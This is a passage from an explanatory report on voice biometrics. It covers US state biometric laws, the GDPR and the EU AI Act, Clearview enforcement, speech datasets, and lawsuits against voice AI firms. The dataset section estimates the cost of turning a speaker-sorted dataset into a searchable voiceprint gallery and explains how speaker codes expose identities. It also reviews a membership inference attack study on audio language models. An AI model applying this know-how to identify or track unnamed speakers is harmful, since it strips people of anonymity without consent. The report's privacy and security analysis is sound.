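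Ruth lives in Illinois and recorded the podcast there, so the company's location would probably not defeat her claim. She might recover $1,000 for the collection, or $5,000 if the company was reckless, and perhaps more for the sale and disclosure. If the index held 100,000 people from Illinois, claims for collection alone would total $100 million to $500 million. The earlier estimate for computing the whole index was at most about $600,000, so for a company that can be sued, the legal risk is a much bigger deterrent than the cost of the technology.

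The law hardly deters someone who can't easily be found. A former partner who searches council meetings at home needs Ruth's release, just as a company does, but Ruth would have to discover the search before she could sue. The same is true of a company that uses an index secretly.

### Texas, Washington, Colorado and California

Other states restrict voiceprints, but most leave enforcement to public officials. The next table compares the laws most relevant to a voice search.

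| Law | Who can sue | Does it cover an embedding from a public recording? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, BIPA | the person affected | probably, if it can identify someone |
| Texas, biometric law | attorney general | probably, if it is a voiceprint taken for a commercial purpose |
| Washington, 2017 biometric law | attorney general | no |
| Washington, 2023 health data law | attorney general, and people with a financial loss | probably, if it identifies someone |
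| Colorado, privacy law | attorney general and district attorneys | yes, if the company uses it to identify people |
| California, privacy law | state officials; individuals only after certain security breaches | probably, if the company collected it without the person's knowledge |

Texas requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing a voiceprint for a commercial purpose, but unlike Illinois, it does not require written consent. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, and the state has used the law against Meta and Google. Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), filed by a law firm suing Meta, cites the $1.4 billion that Meta agreed to pay Texas in 2024 over biometric data. In 2025 Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion. Texas had accused it of collecting voiceprints and face geometry through products such as Google Assistant and Google Photos, but the settlement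 also covered location tracking and private browsing, so it is unclear how much of the amount was for the voiceprint claim.

Texas also addresses public recordings in an amendment in force since January 2026. A company cannot treat the presence of someone's voice or face online as consent unless that person made the recording public themselves. Ruth's podcast and her colleague's video would not count as consent, because other people posted them. A woman who posts her own videos has less protection, even if, like Ruth, she never intended to create a voiceprint.

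Washington's 2017 law lists voiceprints but excludes audio recordings and any data generated from them. A voice index is built entirely from recordings, so the law would not protect Ruth from one. The state's My Health My Data Act of 2023 fills part of the gap because it also covers biometric data, including voice recordings from which software can extract an identifying template. Its exception for public information does not apply to biometric data that a business collects without consent. People can sue under the act through the state's consumer protection law, but they have to show an injury to their business or property. A woman who lost her job because of a voice match might be able to show this, but fear alone would probably not be enough.

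Colorado strengthened its rules in July 2025 and now requires companies to get consent before collecting a biometric identifier. As in Texas, Ruth would have to persuade public officials to act on her behalf.

California's privacy law comes closest to treating a recording itself as biometric, since it covers voice recordings from which a voiceprint can be extracted. It gives residents rights such as having their data deleted, but generally does not require a business to get their consent first. It applies only to businesses that are above a certain size or that trade heavily in personal data, so it would not cover someone searching at home.

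Californians who want to sue over a voiceprint therefore have to look for another law. One Messenger user sued under an anti-hacking law, according to MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026). Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that a federal judge dismissed his case in September 2026 because he had agreed, when he opened his account, to let Meta use his data. The separate case under Illinois law continues, according to Kimery's *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized* (2026). Ruth has no account with the podcast index and has agreed to nothing, so that defence would not work against her. But if she lived in California, she would still need a law that allowed her to sue.

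## What do the GDPR and the EU AI Act require?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, makes it very hard to run a searchable index of strangers' voices lawfully. A company would normally need each speaker's explicit consent, even if the recordings are public. The EU's newer AI Act adds limited protection because its ban on scraping covers faces but not voices. The GDPR's main weakness is enforcement, especially against companies with no office in Europe.

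### When a recording becomes biometric data

Suppose Ruth and her town are in an EU country. The GDPR covers personal data, which means any information about a person who can be identified by means reasonably likely to be used. The council recording is clearly personal data because it includes her full name. The podcast very likely is too, because a voice match can now connect it to the council recording. A company would therefore need a legal basis just to download the podcast, whereas the Illinois law probably would not apply until the company computed an embedding.

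Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as data that results from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms their unique identification. A recording alone does not meet this definition, and the regulation's preamble makes the same distinction for photographs. The data an encoder produces from Ruth's speech fits the definition well, since an encoder is designed to tell voices apart.

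Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing biometric data to uniquely identify a person unless one of ten exceptions applies. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, confirmed in December 2023 that processing under an exception also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6, such as consent or a legitimate interest.

Whether Article 9 applies depends on the purpose of the processing, so it probably does not cover a program that computes embeddings only to separate the speakers in one meeting and then deletes them. But in guidelines on video cameras, the European Data Protection Board, a body of national regulators, concluded that Article 9 does cover software meant to recognise when someone returns. The Board did not make this depend on knowing the person's name, so by the same reasoning, a company that links Ruth's podcast to her colleague's video needs an exception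 even if it doesn't know her surname.

### Explicit consent

Consent under the GDPR has to be informed, specific and freely given. The company must be able to prove it, and the speaker can withdraw it at any time. Ruth agreed to talk on a podcast, which is not explicit consent to a voiceprint.

The UK's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), failed this test even though it had each person on the telephone. From January 2017 it asked callers to repeat the phrase "my voice is my password" so that software could recognise them on later calls, and it enrolled about seven million people. The campaign group Big Brother Watch complained, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, found that HMRC had not given callers enough information or a proper chance to refuse. In May 2019, when the EU's GDPR still applied in Britain, the ICO gave HMRC 28 days to delete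 every voiceprint it held without explicit consent. HMRC said it would delete about five million.

A podcast index would find it much harder to get valid consent, because it usually has no contact with the people whose voices it enrols. A town council could ask its speakers for consent, but it could not safely make enrolment a condition of speaking, because residents who had to accept a voiceprint in order to speak would not be consenting freely.

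### Does publishing speech also publish the voiceprint?

Another exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) read it narrowly in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, so a company may not be able to rely on it even if it uses only open recordings.

In that case, Meta had collected data about Facebook users' activity on other websites and linked it to their accounts. The judges held that visiting a website about a health condition, for example, does not manifestly make the visit public. Information that users enter there, or reveal by clicking a "Like" button, becomes public only if they have explicitly chosen beforehand to show it to an unlimited number of people. If that choice depends on privacy settings, they must have made it with full knowledge of the facts.

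Ruth chose to let an unlimited number of people hear the podcast, but it seems doubtful that she explicitly chose to publish her voiceprint. The voiceprint did not exist when she spoke, and few podcast guests know that one can be computed from a recording. A company could still argue that her voiceprint was public too, since anyone with free software can compute it from the episode.

The European Data Protection Board takes the same view of faces, advising police that publishing a photograph does not manifestly make public the biometric data that software can extract from it. The Court of Justice has not yet decided whether this also applies to voices, but the company's argument seems weak. It is weaker still for the other two recordings, because the exception requires the person to have made the data public herself. The council published the recording of the meeting, and her colleague posted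 the video.

Ruth talks on the podcast about giving up drinking, which raises another problem. Article 9 also protects health data, and in the Meta case the judges applied it to linking data in a way that can reveal such information. Ruth may have made her drinking public, but not its connection to her full name and street, which a customer of the index would learn.

A later Court of Justice ruling, from October 2024, supports this distinction. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The court held that even if he had made that fact public, Meta could not use his statement to justify processing data about his sexual orientation obtained elsewhere.

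### Legitimate interests and the compiled profile

A company that somehow satisfied Article 9 would still need a basis under Article 6. Without consent, it would probably rely on its legitimate interest in running a search service. In the Meta case, the judges set three conditions for a social network that wanted to rely on this basis:

- it has told people what the interest is;
- it processes only the data that is strictly necessary for that interest;
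- people's own interests and rights do not outweigh it.

The 2014 *Google Spain* ruling shows why the last condition would be difficult to meet. Google searches for Mario Costeja González's name returned two 1998 newspaper notices about an auction of his property to pay social security debts. He had settled the matter years before. The Court of Justice held that Google had to remove the links from searches for his name if the information was no longer relevant, although the newspaper could keep the notices online.

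The judges were concerned that a name search gives any internet user a "structured overview" of a person's life, using facts that would otherwise have been very difficult to connect. Their reasoning is close to the U.S. Supreme Court's about rap sheets, but the European judges applied it to a private company and to pages that stayed public. A voice index can connect more than Google did, because it links recordings that do not contain the person's name.

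Under *Google Spain*, the public's interest can outweigh a person's claim if that person has a role in public life, so a mayor would have a weaker claim than Ruth.

In 2019, the Court of Justice accepted that a search engine cannot check every page for sensitive data in advance. The engine's duty begins when someone asks it to remove a link. A voice index company might cite this ruling, but it has much less reason to wait for complaints because it creates the voiceprints itself, whereas the search engine only linked to sensitive facts that others had published.

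### Telling strangers and letting them object

A company that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person it concerns must normally tell that person within a month what data it holds, where the data came from and why it wants it. This duty is hard to meet for a voice index, because the company has no address for most of the people in it. The GDPR makes an exception if telling people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The company must then take other steps, such as publishing a notice, which Ruth would see only if she already suspected that the index existed.

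If she does find out, she can object to processing based on legitimate interests. The company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons that outweigh hers. She can also demand that it erase data it processed unlawfully, and it usually has a month to respond.

However, the company may need a sample of Ruth's voice to find her entries. The GDPR lets a company refuse many requests if it cannot tell which data belongs to the person, unless she supplies something that identifies her. A man in Hamburg had to send a photograph to Clearview AI, the face-search company that the ACLU sued in Illinois, to learn whether it had a template of his face. It did, and in 2021 Hamburg's regulator told the company to delete the template. The order covered only him, so everyone else in the database would have had to file their own complaint.

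### Reporters, archives and private searchers

Reporters have more freedom under the GDPR than under the Illinois law. Article 85 requires member states to make any exemptions needed to reconcile privacy with freedom of expression, and these can cover Article 9. The Court of Justice interprets journalism broadly, and held in 2019 that filming police officers and posting the video on YouTube might count. A reporter who wants to find an unnamed property developer in old council meetings would have a good argument for an exemption, although the exemptions vary by country. The operator of a commercial index would have a poor argument, since the court in *Google Spain* did not accept that Google ran its search engine solely for journalism.

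Archives and researchers can use a separate Article 9 exception, but only if EU or national law allows the work and protects the people recorded. A historian who follows one activist through decades of hearings would need such a law. Local government has no general exemption like the one in Illinois, so a council that enrols residents without their consent would also need a law to rely on.

The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity. This could leave Ruth unprotected against a former partner who searches for her at home and publishes nothing. The Court of Justice reads the exemption narrowly, and in 2014 it refused to apply it to a homeowner whose security camera filmed a public street. Tracking Ruth across public recordings also reaches well outside the searcher's household, so a court might refuse the exemption here too. Ruth would not need to establish this in Illinois,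 because the law there covers searches by individuals.

### Fines that Clearview has not paid

According to noyb, the privacy group led by Schrems, the French, Greek, Italian and Dutch regulators found that Clearview's collection of faces from the open web violated the GDPR and fined the company roughly €100 million in total. The Dutch fine was €30.5 million. The Dutch regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said that anyone with a photo on the internet could end up in Clearview's database (Fortune, 2024).

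The legal objections to Clearview apply almost unchanged to voices, because Article 9 of the GDPR protects all biometric data used to identify people. But fines against Clearview have been hard to collect. When France fined the company in 2022, its chief executive replied that it had no customers or premises there and was not subject to EU privacy law. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports that, according to noyb, Clearview has not paid its fines. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria to see whether prosecution would be more effective.

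British judges have looked most closely at whether European privacy law applies to such a company. The UK's version of the GDPR covers a foreign company if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. The ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). A lower tribunal held that the ICO had no power to fine Clearview, whose customers were foreign police forces and security agencies.

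In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc*. It held that software can monitor behaviour by automatically collecting, sorting and storing data for possible later profiling, even if nobody is watching. The law also covers a company whose data processing relates to monitoring by its customers. Both points would help the ICO against a foreign voice index, which collects and sorts recordings so customers can look people up.

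Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026) describes the three grounds of appeal in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone itself or that its processing relates to its customers' monitoring. It also argues that work for foreign states falls outside the law. That argument would not help a company that sells searches to recruiters or landlords. The appeal appears to be undecided. If Clearview loses, a tribunal must still rule on whether the fine was justified.

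Regulators can be slow to collect fines even from companies with large European offices. Ireland's regulator, which supervises many of the big American technology companies, has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines. According to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), companies have paid barely €20 million of this because a court must confirm each fine before it is due.

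Even when a foreign company doesn't pay a fine, the fine serves as a warning to its customers in Europe, whom regulators can penalize more easily. In 2021, Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police for using Clearview. A European employer that searched a foreign voice index for recordings of its staff would take a similar risk.

### A scraping ban for faces only

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to how people use them and bans some uses, including building or expanding facial recognition databases by "untargeted scraping" of images from the internet or security cameras. This ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, compared with €20 million or 4% under the GDPR.

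The ban does not cover voices. The Act refers only to "facial images", and the European Commission confirmed in its February 2025 guidelines that collecting other biometric data, "such as voice samples", falls outside the ban. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, also illustrates the ban with a tool that collects facial images in *Prohibited practices*.

Oddly, this means that if a company downloads millions of videos at random, the AI Act forbids it to build a searchable database of the faces in them, but not of the voices. Legislators probably had Clearview in mind, because no comparable business existed for voices. The Commission's example of a banned system closely resembles Clearview's.

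The reasons given for the ban on untargeted scraping to build face databases also apply to voices. The Act's preamble mentions a feeling of mass surveillance, and the Commission adds that scraping denies people the right to remain anonymous. An anonymous podcast guest has at least as much to lose as someone in the background of a photograph. The Commission also states that posting a photo of oneself is not consent to join a face database, and that no legal basis in the GDPR could justify untargeted scraping to build one. It did not extend this conclusion to voices, although Article 9 of the GDPR does not distinguish between faces and voices.

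Even if legislators extended the ban to voices, a company could still collect recordings of a named list of speakers, because the ban does not cover searches for specific people. However, the Commission warns against building a complete database by scraping one group after another.

### Remote biometric identification

Voice search is more likely to fall under the Act's rules on *remote biometric identification*, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The Act treats such systems as "high-risk", so they are legal if they meet certain requirements and no other law forbids them.

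The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give two examples that closely match the searches described earlier. One is face or voice recognition that finds selected people, such as public figures, in media archives. The other is software that identifies speakers by comparing recordings with a database of known voiceprints. The draft also lists a private company's voice database as a possible reference database. These examples could change because the guidelines are still a draft.

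According to the draft, people are actively involved only if they take part knowingly, for example by stepping up to a sensor designed for the purpose. Telling them about the system is not enough, so a sign in the council chamber would not exempt voice recognition there from the rules.

The Act exempts biometric verification, but it defines the term more narrowly than engineers do, as confirming that someone is who they claim to be, such as when a customer telephones a bank. A stranger who compares the podcast with one recording of Ruth is also making a one-to-one check, but no one has claimed an identity for it to confirm. Under the draft, a reference database may contain only one person, so software sold for this purpose might well be high-risk.

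Linking voices without naming them is less clearly covered. The draft excludes software that connects criminal cases through biometric samples without establishing who anyone is. A company that only grouped unnamed voices, as the researchers did with the Dutch radio tapes before adding known speakers, could argue that it is excluded too, but only until it attached names. The GDPR may apply even before then, because regulators treat recognising a returning person as unique identification.

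A company might also claim an exemption for "preparatory" tasks, since the Act's preamble lists indexing, searching and linking among them. That claim seems unlikely to succeed for a service that outputs a person's name. The draft denies the exemption to systems that produce a specific evaluation of the case or that profile people.

The main requirements are to manage risks, test accuracy, keep logs and provide human oversight. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This could catch some of the false matches that large galleries produce. But if both people only listen to the clips, they may make the same mistake, and a second check does not protect someone whom the software has identified correctly. Police who search recordings for a suspect will also need permission, within 48 hours at the latest, from a court or from an administrative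 authority whose binding decisions a court can review.

A stricter rule bans police from using live remote identification in public places, except in cases such as terrorist threats and searches for missing people. The ban would cover software that identified speakers for the police during an open council meeting. It does not cover searches of old recordings, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude online spaces because they are not physical places.

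This table shows which rules apply to a company that builds a voice index from public podcasts.

| Rule | Does it cover the index? | In effect from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 9 | yes, if it identifies people | May 2018 |
| AI Act, ban on scraping | no, faces only | February 2025 |
| AI Act, ban on live identification by police | no | February 2025 |
| AI Act, high-risk requirements | probably | December 2027 |

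### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws, and legislators have since adopted the part about AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies this part as Regulation 2026/1744. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for remote biometric identification and other stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027.

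The delay gives voice search companies 16 more months without these requirements. Some may avoid them for longer, because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design changes significantly.

The new regulation did not extend the scraping ban to voices. It added two bans, on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains. The regulation also gives companies more freedom to process sensitive data when they look for bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That could help a developer check whether its encoder makes more false matches for some ethnic groups.

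The changes to the GDPR are not yet law. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and still has to negotiate with the European Parliament. In mid-November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described them as planned. Much of the dispute is about AI training. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) criticises the Council for opening personal data to it.

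For voice search, the definition of personal data may matter more. The Commission wanted to specify that information is not personal data for a company that cannot itself identify the person, even if someone else can. A company with Ruth's podcast embedding but no recording of her full name could have used this to argue that the GDPR did not apply to it, much as Meta argued about face signatures in Illinois. The Council would keep the present definition, according to *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White, 2026).

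The Commission also proposed a new Article 9 exception for checking someone's identity when the biometric data, or the means of using it, stays under that person's sole control. The exception would suit a voice lock on a phone but would not help a company that keeps strangers' voiceprints on its own servers.

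## Did the people in speech training datasets consent?

Most people in the large speech datasets taken from YouTube agreed to no more than letting others hear their recordings. Volunteers recorded themselves for Common Voice, another speech dataset, so that developers could train software, but even they did not agree to let anyone identify them by voice.

Encoders learned to distinguish voices by training on datasets like these, which is why a search can find Ruth. A dataset sorted by speaker can also serve as a gallery, so the people in it may become searchable too.

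### Celebrities, channel owners and volunteers

Researchers at the University of Oxford released VoxCeleb in two parts, in 2017 and 2018, using a method that required no contact with the speakers. They took the names of celebrities from existing collections of faces, searched YouTube for each name and downloaded the top results. Face recognition found the celebrity in each video, and another program checked that the lips moved in time with the sound.

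VoxBlink2 applied a similar method to ordinary YouTube users. Lin and colleagues searched for accounts with keywords in 18 languages and chose people whose profile picture was a photograph of themselves. They collected over six million one-minute videos, using only the first minute of longer ones. Their software compared the faces in each person's videos with the profile picture and used the closest matches to train a face classifier. The software then kept the passages in which that person was visibly speaking and nobody else was talking.

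The resulting dataset covers 111,284 people and 16,672 hours of speech. The average person contributes about nine minutes, from 19 videos that span 786 days. The celebrities in the training part of VoxCeleb2 contribute about 24 minutes each. Celebrities give interviews to reach strangers, but someone with a small fishing channel may have expected a few dozen viewers.

Lin and colleagues designed their search tests to resemble an exam room, an office building and a major event. Their funding came from a joint project of China Mobile's research institute and Wuhan University to develop a large voiceprint model for telephone use. The paper has no section on consent or ethics.

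Common Voice, which the Mozilla Foundation started, asks volunteers to record themselves, mostly by reading sentences aloud. The volunteers give up their copyright under CC0, a public domain dedication, so copyright doesn't restrict how anyone uses the recordings. But people who download the collection from Mozilla agree not to try to identify the speakers.

Newer collections are much larger. In August 2025 the chipmaker NVIDIA released Granary, which has about a million hours of speech, 60 times as much as VoxBlink2. *NVIDIA BIPA Complaint* (2026), filed against the company by the law firm Loevy & Loevy, lists Granary's main sources as two collections of YouTube videos, recordings of the European Parliament, and audiobooks from LibriVox, whose volunteers place their readings in the public domain. NVIDIA used Granary to train models that transcribe and translate speech, tasks that do not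 require identifying the speaker.

### Publishing, copying, training and identifying

Someone who calls a recording "public" may have any of four permissions in mind:

- to publish the recording, so that other people can hear it;
- to copy it, which is up to whoever owns the copyright;
- to train a speech model on it;
- to extract an identity from it, for example by computing an embedding and looking for the same voice elsewhere.

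Suppose Ruth's colleague posted the old workplace video under a Creative Commons licence, as the uploaders in Granary's YouTube sources did with theirs. The colleague owns the copyright and can let anyone copy the video. But Ruth, who is talking off camera, probably owns no copyright in it, and nobody asked her. The current Creative Commons attribution licence expressly does not license privacy or publicity rights, and the colleague could not give away Ruth's rights anyway. The licence therefore permits copying but does not settle whether anyone may make a voiceprint of Ruth.

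This table shows which permissions the speakers or copyright owners gave for each collection.

| Collection | Publish | Copy | Train a model | Identify the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxCeleb | usually | no general licence from the video owners | no sign that anyone asked | no sign that anyone asked |
| VoxBlink2 | yes, users posted the videos | no licence described | no sign that anyone asked | no sign that anyone asked |
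| Common Voice | yes | yes, under CC0 | yes | no, downloaders promise not to try |
| Granary, YouTube recordings | by the uploader | yes, under the uploader's licence | only through that licence | no sign that anyone asked |
| Granary, LibriVox recordings | yes | yes, public domain | only through the public domain dedication | no sign that anyone asked |

Common Voice releases its recordings under CC0, which goes further than an ordinary copyright licence because volunteers also waive some privacy and publicity rights in their "image or likeness". A company might argue that this waiver covers their voices too. But a general waiver doesn't meet the GDPR's requirement of explicit consent to a particular use, or Illinois's requirement of a written release after the company has stated its purpose. Mozilla's ban on identifying speakers also makes it hard to argue that volunteers expected their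 recordings to be used for speaker identification.

Using a recording without permission is not always illegal. EU copyright law lets research organisations copy material they can lawfully access in order to analyse it with software, and lets others do so unless the owner has opted out. In the United States, companies argue that training is fair use, an exception to copyright. Both the EU rules and fair use concern copying. ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law* reports law professor Matthew Kugler's view that suing under the Illinois biometric law could let plaintiffs avoid the fair use defence altogether.

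The best argument for collecting speech without asking is that it produces better software. In one of Lin and colleagues' experiments, training on VoxBlink2 before VoxCeleb2 cut the equal error rate from 0.61% to 0.34%. A wide range of speakers may also help reduce the unequal error rates described earlier, since developers need recordings from each group and a dataset made up only of volunteers might leave some groups out.

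Researchers can ask for consent without collecting less speech. Common Voice has gathered more than 30,000 hours from volunteers, nearly twice as much as VoxBlink2. It is less useful for training speaker encoders because many volunteers record on one device in a short period, whereas VoxBlink2 has recordings of the same people in different rooms over several years. A company could pay people to make such varied recordings. This would cost far more than downloading videos, but people would at least know that their voices were being used to improve the software.

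The improvement also affects people outside the dataset. The fishing enthusiast's nine minutes help an encoder recognise Ruth, so even if everyone in a training set fully consented, their consent would not cover the people others later use the software to find.

### Replacing names with codes

Researchers often replace speakers' names with codes before they share recordings. This hides people's identities fairly well in a table of survey answers, but a recording still contains the speaker's voice, and anyone who has another recording labeled with the speaker's name can compare the two.

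In Lin and colleagues' search tests, the software matched voices using only samples sorted by speaker, without names. With five samples from each of 6,000 people, and no option to reject a match, it ranked the right person first in 96.7% of searches. If one of a speaker's samples came from a named recording, the name would apply to everything else under that speaker's code.

The codes that label speakers and recordings in a dataset can make people easier to identify. Common Voice gives every clip from the same account the same code, so someone who recognises the voice in one clip can find the rest without comparing any more voices. VoxCeleb's folders include the identifier of each YouTube video, so anyone can open the original page and read the title.

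Turning such a collection into a gallery is cheap. At the encoder speeds given earlier, processing VoxBlink2 would take 72 to 283 hours on one graphics card, or about $36 to $141 at 50 cents an hour. The clips are already sorted by speaker, so they don't need diarization. The gallery would take up about 114 MB. A blind search would produce many false matches, but checking one suspected channel owner would take only one comparison.

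Mozilla's rule against identifying speakers deters researchers who want to keep their access and reputation, but it does not make a search impossible. CC0 also allows people to pass copies of the dataset to others who might never have agreed to the rule.

### What does a trained model keep?

The information a speech model retains about the speakers in its training data depends on the kind of model and on which parts the developer saves. The model does not normally store the recordings as audio files.

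Speaker encoders are the clearest case because the reference vectors used to train them are in effect a list of voiceprints. Engineers discard these vectors before using the encoder, but anyone who saved the complete training file still has them. Even if every copy is deleted, the developer has already computed a representation of each person's voice, which could matter under a law that requires consent before collection.

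Audio language models have no such list. Anything they retain about a speaker is spread across billions of numbers, so researchers look for it indirectly. In *membership inference*, they try to determine whether a particular recording was in a model's training data, usually by checking whether the model predicts it with unusually high confidence.

Dong, Lin and Lee tried this in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (March 2026) on Audio Flamingo 3 and Music Flamingo, two NVIDIA models whose training data is documented. They had the model generate text from each clip, then took 30 measures of its confidence in that text, which a simple classifier combined into one score. They report the probability that a random training clip scores higher than a random clip from outside the training data, so guessing would give 50%.

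They also built tests that used only the recordings, not the model. If such a test can separate training clips from other clips, the two sets must differ in some obvious way, such as length or recording quality. An apparent sign of memory could then just be the model's response to that difference. The next table compares the results for speech with those of a test that used only basic properties of the sound.

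| Recordings | Audio Flamingo 3 | Music Flamingo | Sound only, without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, audiobooks | 93.8% | 70.9% | 99.8% |
| GigaSpeech, audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube | 87.6% | 90.5% | 78.9% |
| TED-LIUM, talks | 70.0% | 68.9% | 98.7% |
| VoxPopuli, European Parliament | 62.0% | 68.1% | 66.7% |
| SPGISpeech, company earnings calls | 51.9% | 50.7% | 52.0% |

The 93.8% for LibriSpeech is less alarming than it looks because the test without a model did better. The attack did barely better than guessing on SPGISpeech, which is the fairest speech test because its training and test recordings are hard to tell apart. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models are fairly resistant to this kind of attack.

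GigaSpeech is a possible exception. For both models, the attack beat every test that didn't use a model, the best of which scored the 78.9% shown in the table. Dong and colleagues warn that GigaSpeech's training and test sets follow different transcription standards, so the attack may have combined several superficial clues. It is still possible that the models memorized some of the podcasts and YouTube videos, which are the recordings that matter most here.

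To separate the voices from the words, the researchers then replaced the original audio with silence, noise, or a synthetic voice reading the same text. On VoxPopuli, Audio Flamingo 3's score fell from 62.0% to 52.1% with silence, 53.9% with noise, and 48.4% with the synthetic voice. Music Flamingo's fell from 68.1% to between 49.8% and 51.6%. Dong and colleagues infer that the models remember a particular voice saying particular words, not the voice or the words alone.

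That inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Replacing the audio also removes the differences in sound that let the test without a model reach 66.7%. That test's scores had little correlation with the attack's, which suggests the two were picking up different things. On SPGISpeech, though, the original signal was so weak that it could hardly have dropped.

The experiment also tested only single clips, but a narrator may have thousands, and weak signals from many clips can add up. If the 51.9% on SPGISpeech reflected real memorization and each clip gave independent evidence, combining 1,000 clips from one person would raise it to about 93%. Neither assumption is safe, especially since the sound-only test scored 52.0% on the same recordings. Still, the single-clip result does not rule out a successful test that combines many clips from one person.

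Other models clearly retain something about well-known speakers. GPT-4o could usually name the YouTuber Grant Sanderson from a clip, so it must have kept some link between his voice and his name. Nobody has shown that a model keeps such a link for a person with nine minutes of recordings.

### Asking a company to delete a voice

Under the GDPR, a speaker in a training set could demand that a company delete the original recordings if it processed them unlawfully. It is less clear whether the company must also change or delete the model.

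In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the chance of extracting personal data about people in the training set from the model itself must be insignificant, and so must the chance of obtaining it, even by accident, through questions to the model. Assessments of both chances must take account of all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

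The Board mentioned a model tuned on one person's recordings to imitate their voice as an example of a model that contains personal data. At the other extreme, a general transcription model might well be anonymous. GPT-4o, as tested, would be hard to call anonymous with respect to Sanderson, because a user could get his name by playing the model a recording of his voice.

Dong and colleagues' results would help a company argue that a model is anonymous, because the Board includes membership inference among the attacks regulators should consider. The results would not be enough alone, because the Board also expects companies to consider other attacks, such as making a model reproduce its training data, and to document their work. A company can test its model more thoroughly than outsiders can, because it knows which recordings it used.

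The same weak results are a problem for someone who wants her voice removed. If Ruth suspects that a company trained a model on her podcast, a test that does little better than guessing cannot confirm it. If the company later says it has retrained the model without her podcast, she cannot check that either. She has to rely on the company's records, or on a regulator with the power to inspect them.

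Regulators can order a company to delete an unlawfully collected dataset or, in some cases, a model trained on it. But if the company makes the model anonymous, the European Data Protection Board considers that the GDPR does not apply to the model's later operation, even if the training was unlawful. The company could still be fined for the training, but it could keep using the model.

Anonymity in this sense gives the public little protection. Without its layer of reference vectors, a speaker encoder might reveal nothing about the people whose speech trained it, and so pass the Board's test, but it could still turn Ruth's council recording into a voiceprint. The Opinion covers what models contain and how developers build them, and largely sets aside the special rules for biometric data in Article 9.

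### Narrators and journalists sue nine companies

In May 2026, Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators filed class actions against Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Samsung and the voice software company ElevenLabs. Loevy & Loevy's *Illinois Journalists, Actors, and Vocal Artists File Class-Action Lawsuits*, a statement by their lawyers, alleges that the companies took voiceprints from recordings on the internet and elsewhere without the notice and written release that BIPA requires. The plaintiffs include the broadcaster Carol Marin, the podcaster Yohance Lacour and Lindsey Dorcus, who has narrated more than 200 audiobooks.

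The plaintiffs also accuse the companies of commercially exploiting their identities and of deceptive business practices. In their complaint against NVIDIA, they seek separate damages under five parts of BIPA, which could come to $25,000 per person if the violations were reckless. They also ask the court to make NVIDIA destroy its voice models or retrain them without the plaintiffs' data.

According to that complaint, the voiceprints are "encoded in the parameters" of NVIDIA's models, not stored in a database from which the company could delete them. Anyone can download some of these models, so retraining would not remove the copies that other people already have. The general claim about parameters is hard to prove, and Dong and colleagues' results offer it little support, although the models they tested produce text rather than speech.

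NVIDIA's description of how it trained its Magpie speech generator gives the plaintiffs a better technical argument. The company judged the generated speech with speaker verification software, which normally computes and compares embeddings. If NVIDIA computed embeddings from the plaintiffs' recordings, those would resemble voiceprints much more than the finished model does, even if the company kept them only briefly. The complaint does not establish that NVIDIA did this with the plaintiffs' recordings.

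It also accuses NVIDIA of guarding against its customers' misuse of people's voices but not its own. NVIDIA tells users to clone only the voices of people who have agreed, and it limited one model, PersonaPlex, to 18 ready-made voices. Loevy & Loevy's *Lacour v Apple Complaint* (2026) makes a similar point about Personal Voice, an Apple feature that keeps a user's recordings on the device and can imitate only the user's own voice. These safeguards suggest that the companies understood the risks of copying a voice, which could help prove recklessness. But asking a customer for consent as they record a sample is far easier than finding everyone who speaks in a million hours of audio.

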